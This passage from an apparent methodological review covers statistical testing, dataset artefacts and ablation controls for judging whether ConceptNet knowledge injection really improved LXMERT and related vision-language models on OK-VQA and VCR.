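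Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/11 (about 0.0045), the next with 0.05/10, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the table above, the smallest p-value is about 0.07, for vehicles, so the procedure stops immediately. Geography would have needed a gain of about 9.3 points to pass the first step.

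Holm's procedure is stricter than no correction but less strict than dividing the significance threshold by the total number of tests for every p-value. With a threshold of 0.05 and p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, simple division counts only the first as significant (0.05/3 is about 0.017), while Holm's procedure counts all three.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's procedure to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points). The analysis had to treat the scores as unpaired because the results for individual questions were not public, and a paired test might have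 confirmed more of the gaps. Even so, a gap of about one point was hard to confirm with 14,042 questions, and most OK-VQA categories have fewer than a thousand.

### Testing the difference between groups

Suppose a test has 1,500 commonsense questions, on which accuracy rises by 2.5 points, and 3,500 others, on which it rises by 1.0. If 15% of answers change, the standard errors of these gains are 1.0 and 0.65 points. The commonsense gain is significant (2.5 standard errors) and the other is not (1.5 standard errors), but this does not show that the knowledge helped only with commonsense questions.

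That conclusion needs a test of *D*, the difference between the two gains. The groups contain different questions, so their squared standard errors add up:

SE(D) = √(1.0² + 0.65²) ≈ 1.2

*D* is 1.5 points, which is 1.25 standard errors from zero. A difference at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the true gain were the same in both groups.

*SIV-Bench* (2025) tests how well models understand social interactions in videos. Adding subtitles did not significantly improve overall accuracy (p = 0.12), but it did significantly improve accuracy on one of the three groups of tasks. The paper concludes that the effect depends on the task, but the reported tests were run separately on each group, so they cannot establish that the effects differ between groups.

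The four categories that Shevchenko and colleagues linked to commonsense contain about 1,800 test questions. By the same calculation, they gained 1.10 points more than the rest, with a standard error of about 1.1. For the model that used ConceptNet in both stages, the difference was 1.69 points, or 1.5 standard errors. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the evidence would be weaker still if the team chose the categories after seeing the results. The 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from about −1.1 to 3.3 points, so the data are consistent with equal gains in all categories and with a clearly larger gain in the commonsense ones.

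One test can also cover all eleven groups, so no one has to decide which ones need commonsense. It subtracts the overall gain of 1.78 from each group's gain, divides by the group's standard error, squares the result, and adds up the eleven squares. If the true gain were the same in every group, the sum would be about 10 on average. Here it is 5.2, so the gains differ less than they usually would by chance. The sum would reach 10 only if as few as 8% of the answers had changed. On these figures, chance is enough to explain the variation between groups, without appealing to ConceptNet's coverage.

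The best result from the text-only DREAM test is also uncertain. Injecting facts from ATOMIC raised accuracy by 5.4 points more on 196 commonsense questions than on 308 others. If 15% of answers changed there too, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audits for bias against subgroups of people. It predicts the result for each of 738 subgroups from the separate effects of its members' attributes, then tests the difference between the actual and predicted results. Across 13 language models, this test flagged an average of 3.0% of subgroups. A baseline that considers one attribute at a time flagged 7.1%, or 52 subgroups per model, and the stricter test flagged only about nine of those 52.

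### How many questions would settle it

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In the example with 5,000 questions, if the true difference between the gains is 1.5 points, the power is only about 24%, so about three out of four such experiments would miss the selective gain.

Extending Miller's sample-size formula to two groups gives the total number of questions *N* needed for 80% power:

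N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / (r(1 − r) × D²)

Here *r* is the share of commonsense questions, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% threshold and the 80% power. With *c* = 0.15, *r* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.015, the formula gives about 25,000 questions, 7,500 of them commonsense questions. That is five times the size of OK-VQA's test set and about as many questions as A-OKVQA has in total, including those for training. An even split between the groups would reduce the number to about 21,000.

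Detecting an overall gain of 1.5 points would take only about 5,200 questions. The two numbers differ by a factor of 1/(r(1 − r)), which *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* derives for medicine. This 2023 review shows that finding out whether a drug works better in one group of patients than in another takes at least four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

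Adding easy-to-collect questions to the larger group helps little. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the uncertainty of such a difference comes mostly from the smallest group. With 1,500 commonsense questions, the standard error of *D* could not fall below 1.0 point even if the test had a million other questions.

Sorting errors further increase the number of questions needed. If a fifth of the questions in each group really belong in the other, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true one, and the test needs almost three times as many questions. With correct sorting, a true difference of 3 points would need only about 6,200 questions, so sorting the questions more carefully may take less work than writing thousands of new ones.

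When a test is too small to have much power, its significant findings also tend to exaggerate the true effect, as Card and colleagues point out. In the example with 5,000 questions, *D* has to exceed about 2.3 points to be significant, so if the true difference were 1.5 points, any significant positive result would overstate it by more than half.

The problem is common in other fields that report results by subgroup. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' medical risks, simulated how many patients per group are needed to detect a fairness gap of 0.05. The simulation detected the gap 73% of the time with 8,000 patients per group and 88% of the time with 12,000. None of the audit's 78 subgroups had as many as 8,000 patients, and the median was 308.

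### The paired bootstrap

The formulas above need simplifying assumptions about partial credit and about seeds. A paired bootstrap avoids most of them by using the actual scores to simulate what other selections of questions might have shown. In the example with two groups, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,500 questions at random from the 1,500 commonsense questions, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the 3,500 others.
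2. Calculate both models' accuracy on the drawn questions, and from these the two gains and *D*.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 values of *D* and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% confidence interval.

Each draw must use the same questions for both models, or the advantage of pairing is lost. Sellam and colleagues also draw the training runs at random, as they do the questions, to account for variation between seeds. With only three runs, as in the LXMERT study, this gives at best a rough estimate of that variation. The runs must also repeat the pretraining, because varying only the fine-tuning leaves out part of the noise. In the experiment on gender and occupation, the measured correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

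The bootstrap is unreliable for very small categories. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals from both the bootstrap and the usual formula were too narrow. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad assumption about each model's accuracy and update it with the observed answers. Their method for paired data would suit a small category like science, but it assumes right-or-wrong answers and would need adapting to OK-VQA's partial credit.

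### The procedure in order

1. **Fix the categories before training.** Write down which questions need the added knowledge and which do not, and calculate whether the groups are large enough. *meval* (2025), a set of tools for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, warns against choosing subgroups for testing after inspecting the results. It also warns against testing every pair, which for eleven categories would mean 55 tests.
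2. **Keep the result for every question.** Chandrahas's software uses a table with one row per answer, which records the question, the model, the score, the category and the run. Every calculation in this section can start from such a table.
3. **Run the paired bootstrap.** If several questions share an image, draw whole images instead of single questions. *PerfArena* (2026), a comparison of the code that language models write, does the equivalent by drawing whole programming problems, because solutions to one problem in different languages are related.
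4. **Test the difference between the groups.** The confidence interval for *D* is the main result, and the two separate gains go beside it.
5. **Correct the tests of single categories.** *PerfArena* states which tests belong together before applying Holm's procedure, for example all 78 pairs of models on one measure. For OK-VQA, that set would be the eleven categories, multiplied by the number of training variants tried.
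6. **Report the counts.** Give the number of questions in each category, and how many answers the added knowledge corrected and how many it spoiled. With those two numbers, any reader can run McNemar's test.

Small categories can still help show where a model fails. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, bases its main claim on 180 sentences. It will also report scores for individual language phenomena, with about nine sentences each, but it labels these scores interpretive and notes the small samples.

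## Ruling out dataset artefacts

A gain can be selective and statistically significant and still have nothing to do with commonsense knowledge. This happens when a dataset artefact is more common in some question types than others, and the added knowledge helps the model exploit it.

### How an artefact can produce a selective gain

Many OK-VQA systems choose their answer from a list of the most frequent answers in the training set, as Jain, Kothyari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Select, Substitute, Search*. Such a system will get a question wrong whenever the correct answer is not on the list.

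Suppose a test has 1,000 commonsense questions and 1,000 others. The right answer is on the list for 80% of the commonsense questions but only 40% of the others. In both groups, the baseline correctly answers half of the questions whose right answer is listed. Researchers then train the model with a knowledge graph, which improves its word vectors. The model gains no usable facts, but it confuses similar answers less often, so its accuracy on questions with a listed answer rises from 50% to 55%.

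| Questions | Commonsense | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on the list | 800 questions, 50% to 55% | 400 questions, 50% to 55% |
| Answer not on the list | 200 questions, 0% to 0% | 600 questions, 0% to 0% |
| All | 40% to 44% | 20% to 22% |

Accuracy rises by 4 points on commonsense questions and by 2 on the others, so *D*, the difference between the two gains, is 2 points. This looks like a commonsense effect, but both question types improved equally where improvement was possible. A larger test would not help, because it would only make the misleading *D* more statistically significant.

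If a share *p* of each group has the artefact, and the method gains *g* points on those questions and nothing on the rest, then

D = (p_need − p_rest) × g

which here is (0.8 − 0.4) × 5 = 2. If the artefact were more common among the other questions, *D* would be negative and could hide a real commonsense effect.

### Overlapping answers and mixed questions in OK-VQA

Jain and colleagues found that 48.9% of the answers in OK-VQA's test set also occur in its training set. Marino and colleagues had limited how often one answer could appear in each set, but the same answer can still appear in both. They report that the 2,000 most common answers cover 88.5% of the test set. This figure is probably higher than 48.9% because it gives more weight to frequent answers, whereas Jain and colleagues seem to count each distinct answer once.

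Overlap lets a model score well by guessing among familiar answers, but a model that learned the answer "umbrella" in training may still reason correctly when it gives that answer for a new picture. Both figures cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether overlap differs by topic, but the most common answers in the dataset suggest that it does. They are "ski", "bake", "surf", "skateboard" and "cook", which belong to sports and cooking. ConceptNet raised LXMERT's accuracy very little in those two categories, so this kind of overlap is not an obvious explanation for the gains in other categories.

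Jain and colleagues also sorted the questions by what they require.

| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object and reasoning with outside knowledge | 18% | "How many chromosomes do these creatures have?" |
| Reading text in the image | 7% | "Which of these streets is famous for theater?" |
| Opinion or speculation | 12% | "Can you guess the celebration where the people are enjoying?" |
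| The rest, with no clear pattern | 63% | "If wearing proper glasses what might this picture do?" |

Even this sorting is debatable. The theatre question is in the group that supposedly needs only reading, but someone who reads the street signs still has to know that Broadway is famous for its theatres. Jain and colleagues also found questions that don't depend on the picture, such as "Pigeons are also known as what?"

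The types matter because they cut across OK-VQA's topic labels. ConceptNet doesn't help a model read text in an image, so a topic with many reading questions would gain less from it whether or not the topic involves commonsense. It would be better to compare the questions in the first row with all the others. Jain and colleagues labelled 2,640 first-row questions, and about 950 of these would be test questions if they are spread evenly across the dataset. If 15% of answers change, as the previous section assumed, the standard error of *D* would be about 1.4 points, and the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 4 points or more.

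They also built a new test, S3VQA, from questions that require identifying an object in the image and knowing a fact about it. For example, a system has to turn "What is this animal poached for?" into "What is elephant poached for?" and then search for the answer. Existing OK-VQA models scored close to zero on S3VQA. This fits the suspicion that the models had relied on familiar answers, but S3VQA is also harder in other ways. It accepts only one answer per question, and software wrote the questions from Wikipedia text, so they mostly test factual knowledge.

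### Wrong labels and exact-match scoring

In *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2*, Reichman, Sundar and colleagues checked OK-VQA and concluded that 41.4% of its 14,055 questions (about 5,800) needed correcting and 10.6% (about 1,500) needed removing. They published the result as OK-VQA Version 2.0 and retrained several models on it. KAT, which combines Wikidata with GPT-3, extended its relative lead over the others, so the errors had affected the size of the gaps between systems.

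Both models usually lose the point when the reference answer is wrong, which shrinks any measured gain. Suppose added knowledge really improves accuracy by 3 points in each of two categories, but 40% of the reference answers in one and 10% in the other are wrong. The measured gains would be 1.8 and 2.7 points, and the 0.9-point difference would come entirely from the labels. The effect on OK-VQA depends on how the errors are spread over its topics, which the overall percentages don't show.

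Scoring can also be inaccurate when the labels are correct. OK-VQA reduces words to their stems and then requires an exact match. If the annotators wrote "video game" and the model outputs "play video game", it scores zero, although most people would accept the answer. If training with a knowledge graph makes the model choose the annotators' wording more often, accuracy rises even if reasoning doesn't improve. The effect could differ by category, because typical answers about people and everyday life, such as "get married" and "cross leg", are easier to phrase in several ways than typical answers about plants and animals, such as "zebra" and "giraffe".

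Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha (2023), in *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations*, examined 100 wrong answers by their own model, 50 each from OK-VQA and A-OKVQA. They found five kinds of error:

- The model lacked the knowledge, for example of when a sport was invented.
- It misjudged something visible, such as a shape or a material.
- It misunderstood the question, for example by answering "suitcase" when the question was what people pack in it.
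- The scoring rejected a plausible answer, mostly because of a plural or a space.
- The dataset itself was at fault, for example because the reference answer was wrong or the question was a matter of opinion.

The last two are faults in the test. The sample contains only answers marked wrong, so it can show where scoring is too strict but not where lucky guesses earned points.

Whitehouse and colleagues also measured human agreement by scoring one randomly chosen human answer per question against the remaining human answers. The average score was 54.98% on OK-VQA and 57.29% on A-OKVQA. The most common human answer to each question scored 80.94% and 66.20%. A model that answered like a typical annotator could therefore lose almost half the available points on OK-VQA, and probably more in categories where people disagree more.

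### Language shortcuts in VCR

In VCR, a model picks an answer about a film scene and then a reason for it. This avoids exact-match scoring, but the answer options introduce shortcuts.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?*, studied four vision-language models from 2019 and 2020. They trained three of them on VCR with and without general pretraining on images and text. Pretraining added 1.0 to 4.5 points on VCR, depending on the model and on whether they scored answers, reasons or both together. For VILLA, one of the three, it added 1.0 point on choosing reasons but 28.1 points on NLVR2, the test about pairs of photographs. The advantage on VCR shrank as training on it continued. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining tasks teach a model to match images with text, which differs from the reasoning VCR is supposed to test, and that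 VCR's film scenes differ from the captioned pictures used in pretraining.

They then tested models without the image or without the question. When the models choose a reason, the question text includes the correct answer, so removing that text removes both the question and the answer.

| Model | Choice | Full input | No image | No question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | Answer | 74.4% | 59.6% | 59.3% |
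| UNITER | Reason | 76.9% | 68.6% | 57.2% |
| VL-BERT | Answer | 72.6% | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| VL-BERT | Reason | 74.0% | 66.0% | 53.5% |
| VILLA | Answer | 75.4% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| VILLA | Reason | 78.7% | 71.0% | 58.8% |

Without the image, UNITER chose the right reason 68.6% of the time, only 8.3 points less often than with it. The image mattered less for choosing a reason than for choosing an answer, even though choosing a reason is the part of VCR that should depend most on reasoning about the scene.

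In *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Ye and Kovashka (2021) had already found one cause. VCR tags the people in each picture as Person1, Person2 and so on. For the question "What does Person1 think of Person2's dress?", the correct answer is that Person1 thinks Person2 looks stunning in her dress, and one wrong option is "She does not approve." The correct answer repeats both tags and the word "dress", so a model can find it by counting repeated words. The correct option shared the most tags with the question in 67.8% of cases when the task was to choose an answer, and in 65.2% when it was to choose a reason.

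To measure how much models relied on person tags shared by the question and the correct option, Ye and Kovashka replaced the tags in the correct option with pronouns and put the question's tag into the wrong options, while trying to keep each option's meaning. When a question mentioned one person, the accuracy of four models fell by about 5 points on answers and 6 on reasons. When it mentioned several people, accuracy fell by only about 2 points on answers and 1 on reasons. Ye and Kovashka think annotators were less willing to list every person in a group, so the correct and wrong options looked more alike.

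The shortcut is therefore stronger for one type of question than another, as in the answer-list example. If a knowledge graph made a model better at matching words, the gain would probably be larger on questions about one person. These shortcuts also raise accuracy by more than knowledge injection does in many cases.

Accuracy could also fall on changed options because the model has never seen options like them. Ye and Kovashka acknowledge this and trained one model, B2T2, on changed options as well. Its accuracy on the changed single-person questions rose from 63.3% to 78.8%, while its accuracy on the original test fell from 68.5% to 67.0%. Accuracy on the changed questions is so high because changing the options removed one shortcut but created another, since the question's tag now appears in the wrong options.

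Whitehouse (2024), in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, notes that many VCR questions require knowing the film's plot, which the dataset doesn't include. The same person wrote each question, its answer and its reason, so no one else corrected subjective answers.

### Checks to run inside each category

Each of the following checks compares the baseline with the enriched model separately in every category, and none of them covers all artefacts.

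| Check | What it can exclude | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | A gain from matching question words with answers | Patterns that involve the image |
| Image only | A gain from matching pictures with answers | Patterns in the question's wording |
| Separate scores for familiar and new answers | A gain from familiarity with the answers | Wrong labels, and training questions that resemble test questions |
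| Rebalanced test set | A gain from the pattern that was rebalanced | Any other pattern |
| Relabelling by hand | A gain from wrong labels or unfair scoring | Shortcuts in well-formed questions |

Marino and colleagues ran a question-only baseline on OK-VQA, using a simple network with and without the image. The table also shows the gain for LXMERT with ConceptNet in pretraining, taken from the earlier breakdown.

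| Category | Question only | Question and image | LXMERT's gain from ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and Climate | 25.74% | 29.92% | −0.05 |
| Science and Technology | 19.76% | 19.29% | −3.81 |
| Cooking and Food | 16.92% | 21.81% | +0.66 |
| Sports and Recreation | 15.94% | 24.69% | +1.11 |
| Vehicles and Transportation | 14.64% | 21.33% | +2.49 |
| Plants and Animals | 14.28% | 21.33% | +1.45 |
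| Brands, Companies and Products | 14.19% | 15.81% | +2.60 |
| People and Everyday Life | 14.02% | 17.15% | +2.38 |
| Other | 13.51% | 19.81% | +2.46 |
| Geography, History, Language and Culture | 11.91% | 11.91% | +5.81 |
| Objects, Material and Clothing | 11.78% | 17.76% | +2.44 |

The wording of weather questions reveals more than twice as much about the answer as the wording of questions about objects and clothing. The image did not help this network on geography and science questions.

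The four categories with the highest question-only accuracy had the four smallest gains, but they should have had the largest if ConceptNet had mainly helped LXMERT guess from the wording. Question-only accuracy averages 13.8% in the four categories that Shevchenko and colleagues linked to commonsense and 15.7% in the others. By the formula above, a gain from guessing would therefore have made *D* slightly negative, so it can't explain the measured *D* of 1.10 points. This evidence is weak because the gains differ no more than chance would produce, and a stronger question-only network might guess well in other categories. T5 later scored almost twice as high from the question alone as the network used here.

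The question-only run should therefore use the same model as the main comparison, with and without the added knowledge. It should also omit the image rather than substitute a random one. On A-OKVQA, the model of Whitehouse and colleagues scored 50.39% with the image and a list of detected objects, 39.16% with the question alone, and 33.48% with the question and a random image. Wrong images mislead the model, so a test with random images would underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text alone.

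A model that answers correctly without the image may be using commonsense rather than guessing. One A-OKVQA question is "Why are the people using umbrellas?", and the answer is that it's raining. A model can get this right from the text alone by using the everyday fact that the question is meant to test. If the gain from a knowledge graph remains when the image is removed, the cause may be commonsense or a pattern in the wording, and the text-only baseline doesn't show which.

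An image-only run gives the model the picture and, in a multiple-choice test, the options, but not the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test for vision-language models, includes this run as well as one without images, because models can do surprisingly well from the answer options alone. Without the question text, UNITER chose the correct reason 57.2% of the time, more than twice the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Some wrong options in VCR mention things unrelated to the scene, so a model can eliminate them without knowing the question. In free-text tests, an image-only run shows how often a model can guess the answer from the picture, such as "ski" from a snowy slope.

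**Familiar and new answers.** Some test answers also occur in training. It is better to keep all the questions and report the gain separately for these familiar answers and for new ones in each category. If the 88.5% coverage is close to the share of OK-VQA test questions with a familiar answer, deleting those questions would leave only about 580, or about 50 per category. The remaining questions would also be unrepresentative, since everyday answers such as "rain" tend to be common and names such as "Alan Turing" rare. In the example with the answer list, reporting the two groups separately shows that the gain is 5 points in both. A model that can only choose from a list always scores zero on new answers, so this check needs a model that writes its answers freely.

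**Rebalanced test sets.** A rebalanced set deliberately breaks a known pattern in the data. According to *FVQA 2.0* (2023), VQA 2.0 pairs each question with two similar images that lead to different answers, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right. *FVQA 2.0* adds adversarial questions to FVQA, a test that volunteers wrote from knowledge-graph facts. Another method gives the training and test sets different distributions of answers, so a model that has learned to answer "two" to most "how many" questions does badly. Such splits show whether a gain depends on answer frequencies, but they don't test for the VCR shortcut, which comes from repeated words in the answer options.

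Two people can check a sample of questions from each category by hand, without seeing the models' answers. For each question, they can record whether it needs the image, whether it needs outside knowledge and whether the reference answer is right. With 100 questions per category, an error rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to reveal a category with far worse labels than the rest.

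Checking only the questions that models get wrong is quicker. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used rules to flag 5,477 of 8,831 questions as suspicious, such as those that all 12 models got wrong. Five models then judged the flagged questions, people reviewed the ones judged faulty, and the team removed 1,569. This method finds many labels that mark good answers as wrong, but it can miss a wrong label that most models happen to match.

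A single test can combine several checks. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on 960 questions, repeats its analysis on only the questions each model missed without the image (317 to 498 per model). It also randomly shuffles the results among questions with similar difficulty and the same outcome without the image, to see which patterns language alone could produce. For a knowledge graph, a researcher could shuffle the category labels among questions that match on both the question-only result and whether the answer is familiar or new. If the real *D* is larger than in 95% of the shuffles, those two artefacts are unlikely to explain it.

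### Newer tests without the image

Many tests for current models still contain questions that models can answer without seeing the image. Yuan and colleagues gave five models from different companies only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used tests, and collected eight answers per question from each model. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has expert-level questions from many subjects. The team then removed yes/no questions that the models answered with more than 80% accuracy and other questions they answered with more than 50%, 9,465 questions (40.7%) in all.

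Part of this accuracy comes from the answer options. *DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, converted AI2D to free-text answers, and average accuracy with the image fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. It also reports that models can answer over 70% of VQA 2.0 without the image. That is surprising for a set designed around paired images, and the figure would partly reflect the method if one correct answer from any of several models was enough to count a question as answerable. The chance that at least one of *M* random guesses among *N* options is right is

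1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

so with four options and five guesses it is already 76%.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out the same weakness in its own count. At least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46.1%) correctly without the image, but leaving out one model lowered the share to as little as 38.3%. The paper's results by dataset are more useful. The gain from including the image ranged from 1.2 points on a set of medical questions to 77.3 points on DocVQA, which contains questions about scanned documents. These figures are approximate because one of the models returned empty answers to most questions without the image.

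Test designers can prevent models from answering most questions from the text alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models given a new test without its images scored between 1% and 9%.

However, a commonsense test does not always need a low text-only score. According to Yuan and colleagues, a model can answer a question without the image either because the wording gives the answer away or because the model already has the necessary world knowledge. Their filter removes both kinds of question, so on A-OKVQA it would probably delete the question about umbrellas along with the badly written ones. When measuring the effect of a knowledge graph, it makes more sense to keep such questions, mark them as answerable without the image, and report the accuracy gain on them separately.

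## Testing whether the added knowledge caused the gain

Accuracy by question type shows where a model improved, but different causes can raise accuracy on the same questions. If training with ConceptNet raised LXMERT's accuracy only on food questions, the model might have learned facts about food, or it might only have learned better vectors for food words. Another possibility is that the extra loss term made training more stable in general, which happened to help only on food questions.

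To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change the knowledge while keeping the rest of the training the same. They can delete part of the knowledge, scramble it, or replace it with something that contains no common sense, then check whether the gain disappears.

### Deleting nutrition from ConceptNet

In one such experiment, Shevchenko and colleagues used a keyword search to select 19 nutrition questions from OK-VQA's test set. They then deleted every nutrition entry they could identify in the knowledge base, such as "vitamin", "protein", "fiber" and "health benefit", and retrained the model.

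| Model | Accuracy on the nutrition questions |
|---|---|
| LXMERT without ConceptNet | 71.11% |
| LXMERT with all of ConceptNet | 91.11% |
| LXMERT with ConceptNet minus nutrition | 68.89% |

The whole gain on these questions disappeared, while accuracy on the full test stayed about the same. The team concluded that the deleted knowledge had caused the gain.

This is better evidence than any breakdown by category because it directly changes the suspected cause. If the alignment loss had only stabilised training, the pruned version should have kept most of the gain, since it was still trained with that loss on the rest of ConceptNet. Dataset artefacts are also an unlikely explanation, as all three models answered the same questions with the same reference answers.

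However, the experiment is very small. A gain of 20 points on 19 questions is about four questions. If exactly four answers changed and all four improved, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 12.5%, and the drop after the deletion is no more certain. The percentages also do not fit 19 questions under OK-VQA's scoring. They correspond exactly to 41, 32 and 31 out of 45, as 15 questions answered in three runs would give, so the real number of questions may have been even smaller.

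The nutrition questions also account for only about 4% of ConceptNet's total gain on OK-VQA. They are not typical, since their gain was eleven times the average and the baseline already answered them almost twice as well as the test as a whole. The team does not explain why it chose nutrition. If it chose the topic after noticing that the enriched model did well on it, the 20-point gain would be partly due to that choice. The drop after retraining would be less affected, though a first score that was high by luck tends to fall in any new run.

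A more basic problem is that deleting "vitamin" removes both whatever the model learned about oranges from its vector and the information that "vitamin" is a word like "calcium". In one of the team's examples, the models were asked what health benefit the vegetable in a photograph has. The baseline answered "steam" and the model with ConceptNet answered "fiber". "Fiber" is a good answer for almost any vegetable, so the model needed only to associate it with "health benefit", without knowing anything about the vegetable in the picture.

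A more precise experiment would keep the word "vitamin" and delete only its links to particular foods, then compute new vectors and train again. It would also need a comparison run that deletes the same number of unrelated entries, such as ones about sport, to show how much the nutrition score changes when no relevant knowledge is removed. Shevchenko and colleagues suggest building such tests automatically. Ten topics with 50 questions each would give 500 questions, and if 15% of answers changed, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. The test could then detect a drop of 5 points, but it could not trace a gain as small as the overall 1.78 points.

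### The lexical explanation

The rival explanation is that ConceptNet improved LXMERT's word vectors without giving it usable facts. This is plausible because Numberbatch includes text-based vectors from word2vec, GloVe and a collection of film subtitles.

Shevchenko and colleagues tested LXMERT's knowledge of language with ten probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence from a network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property. The team gave LXMERT sentences without images, averaged the vectors of all words at each of its nine text layers, and reported the best layer for each probe.

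| Property | LXMERT | With ConceptNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words the sentence contains | 56.83% | 66.19% | +9.36 |
| Tense of the main verb | 74.38% | 82.10% | +7.72 |
| Sequence of the main phrases | 67.04% | 71.49% | +4.45 |
| Subject singular or plural | 76.38% | 80.26% | +3.88 |
| Object singular or plural | 75.85% | 79.02% | +3.17 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 66.19% | 68.23% | +2.04 |
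| Length of the sentence | 69.10% | 70.36% | +1.26 |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 59.52% | 60.24% | +0.72 |
| Depth of the grammatical structure | 32.71% | 33.35% | +0.64 |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 51.01% | 50.70% | −0.31 |

The largest gains are on probes of words and their grammatical forms. The last probe comes closest to testing commonsense, because noticing a word that does not belong often takes some knowledge of what normally happens in the world. Both models scored near chance on it. None of the probes tests knowledge of a fact such as what umbrellas are for, so the results can support the lexical explanation but cannot rule out the commonsense one.

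The nearest neighbours also changed mostly to words that a good dictionary would list as related. In the baseline, the words closest to "policemen" were "cowboys", "firefighters", "youths" and "37". With ConceptNet, they were "policeman", "police", "cops" and "constabulary". Many of the new neighbours are other forms of the same word, such as "crept" and "creep" for "creeping", or "depend" and "depends" for "dependent". The baseline already had sensible neighbours for some words that suit descriptions of photographs. For "vintage" it had "retro", "antique", "victorian" and "rustic", and ConceptNet hardly improved on these. The gains seem largest for words that are rare in the captions and questions in LXMERT's training data.

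The gains on SNLI-VE and NLVR2, neither of which requires outside facts, also fit the explanation that the model understood sentences better. With ConceptNet in both training stages, the share of NLVR2 statements that the model judged correctly for every related pair of images rose from 34.65% to 37.56%. Understanding a sentence better would help with all of its image pairs, while a fact about the world would rarely be relevant.

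Still, it is unclear how much the better word vectors help the model answer questions. The probe for word content was most accurate on the first layer and became less accurate with each further layer. By the time LXMERT starts to combine text with the image, the probe's accuracy was 16.11% for the baseline and 18.65% for the enriched model, so the advantage had shrunk from 9.36 points to 2.54. Better language knowledge also does not always raise accuracy. In the LXMERT paper, starting from BERT, which had learned far more about language, lowered accuracy on later tasks. KRISP's transformer, however, gained more than 7 points on OK-VQA from BERT when it had no other pretraining.

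The two explanations also overlap. If a model places the vector for "orange" near the vector for "vitamin", it has learned something about both words and oranges. That may be enough to choose "orange" over "banana", but the vectors do not record relations, so the model would struggle with a question that depends on how two things are connected.

### The controls that were missing

Shevchenko and colleagues compared LXMERT with and without ConceptNet. Three more training runs would have divided the gain into parts. Each run would have used the alignment loss with different target vectors and its own best value of λ.

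| Target vectors for the matched phrases | What a gain over the previous row would indicate |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | |
| Random numbers | The extra loss helps by itself |
| Numberbatch vectors assigned to the wrong phrases | The general layout of the vectors helps |
| GloVe vectors for the right phrases | Word meanings learned from text help |
| Numberbatch vectors for the right phrases | ConceptNet adds something that text alone does not |

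The same four researchers had run most of these controls a year earlier on another model. In *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics* (2020), they added a second output to Pythia, a VQA system that chooses from a fixed list of answers. This output was a vector, and they trained the model to place it closer to the correct answer's vector than to any other answer's. The answer vectors started as random numbers, GloVe vectors, or GloVe vectors shuffled among the answers, so that "basket" might start with the vector for "modern". Training then adjusted them. The researchers tested the model on GQA, which asks about the objects in photographs, their properties and their positions, and averaged each score over five runs.

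| Starting vectors | GQA validation | GQA test-dev | "Choose" questions in test-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Pythia) | 60.13% | 53.46% | 67.93% |
| Random | 60.27% | 53.08% | 67.42% |
| Shuffled GloVe | 60.87% | 53.78% | 70.88% |
| GloVe | 61.48% | 54.40% | 71.12% |

On the validation questions, correct GloVe vectors gained 1.35 points and shuffled vectors gained 0.74, or 55% as much. The team says shuffled vectors still help because training can repair wrong starting vectors and because the wrong vector is better for some answers. GloVe places opposites such as "left" and "right" close together because people use them in similar sentences, but a VQA model has to tell them apart, and shuffling usually separates them.

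The last column shows how a breakdown by question type can mislead. "Choose" questions offer two options, such as "Is the green chair made of wood or metal?", and they improved more than any other type, by 3.19 points. Shuffled vectors, which assign the options' meanings to the wrong answers, produced 2.95 of those points. Without that test, the improvement could be mistaken for evidence that knowing what the options mean helped.

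In her doctoral thesis, Shevchenko reports that ConceptNet's Numberbatch vectors reached 60.97% accuracy on the validation questions, 0.51 points below GloVe's plain text vectors and only 0.10 above shuffled GloVe. She suggests that GloVe probably did better because Pythia also used it for the question words, which made it easier to connect the question with the answers. When she used Numberbatch for both, accuracy fell below the baseline. Numberbatch did beat GloVe when the model had to produce answers it had not seen in training.

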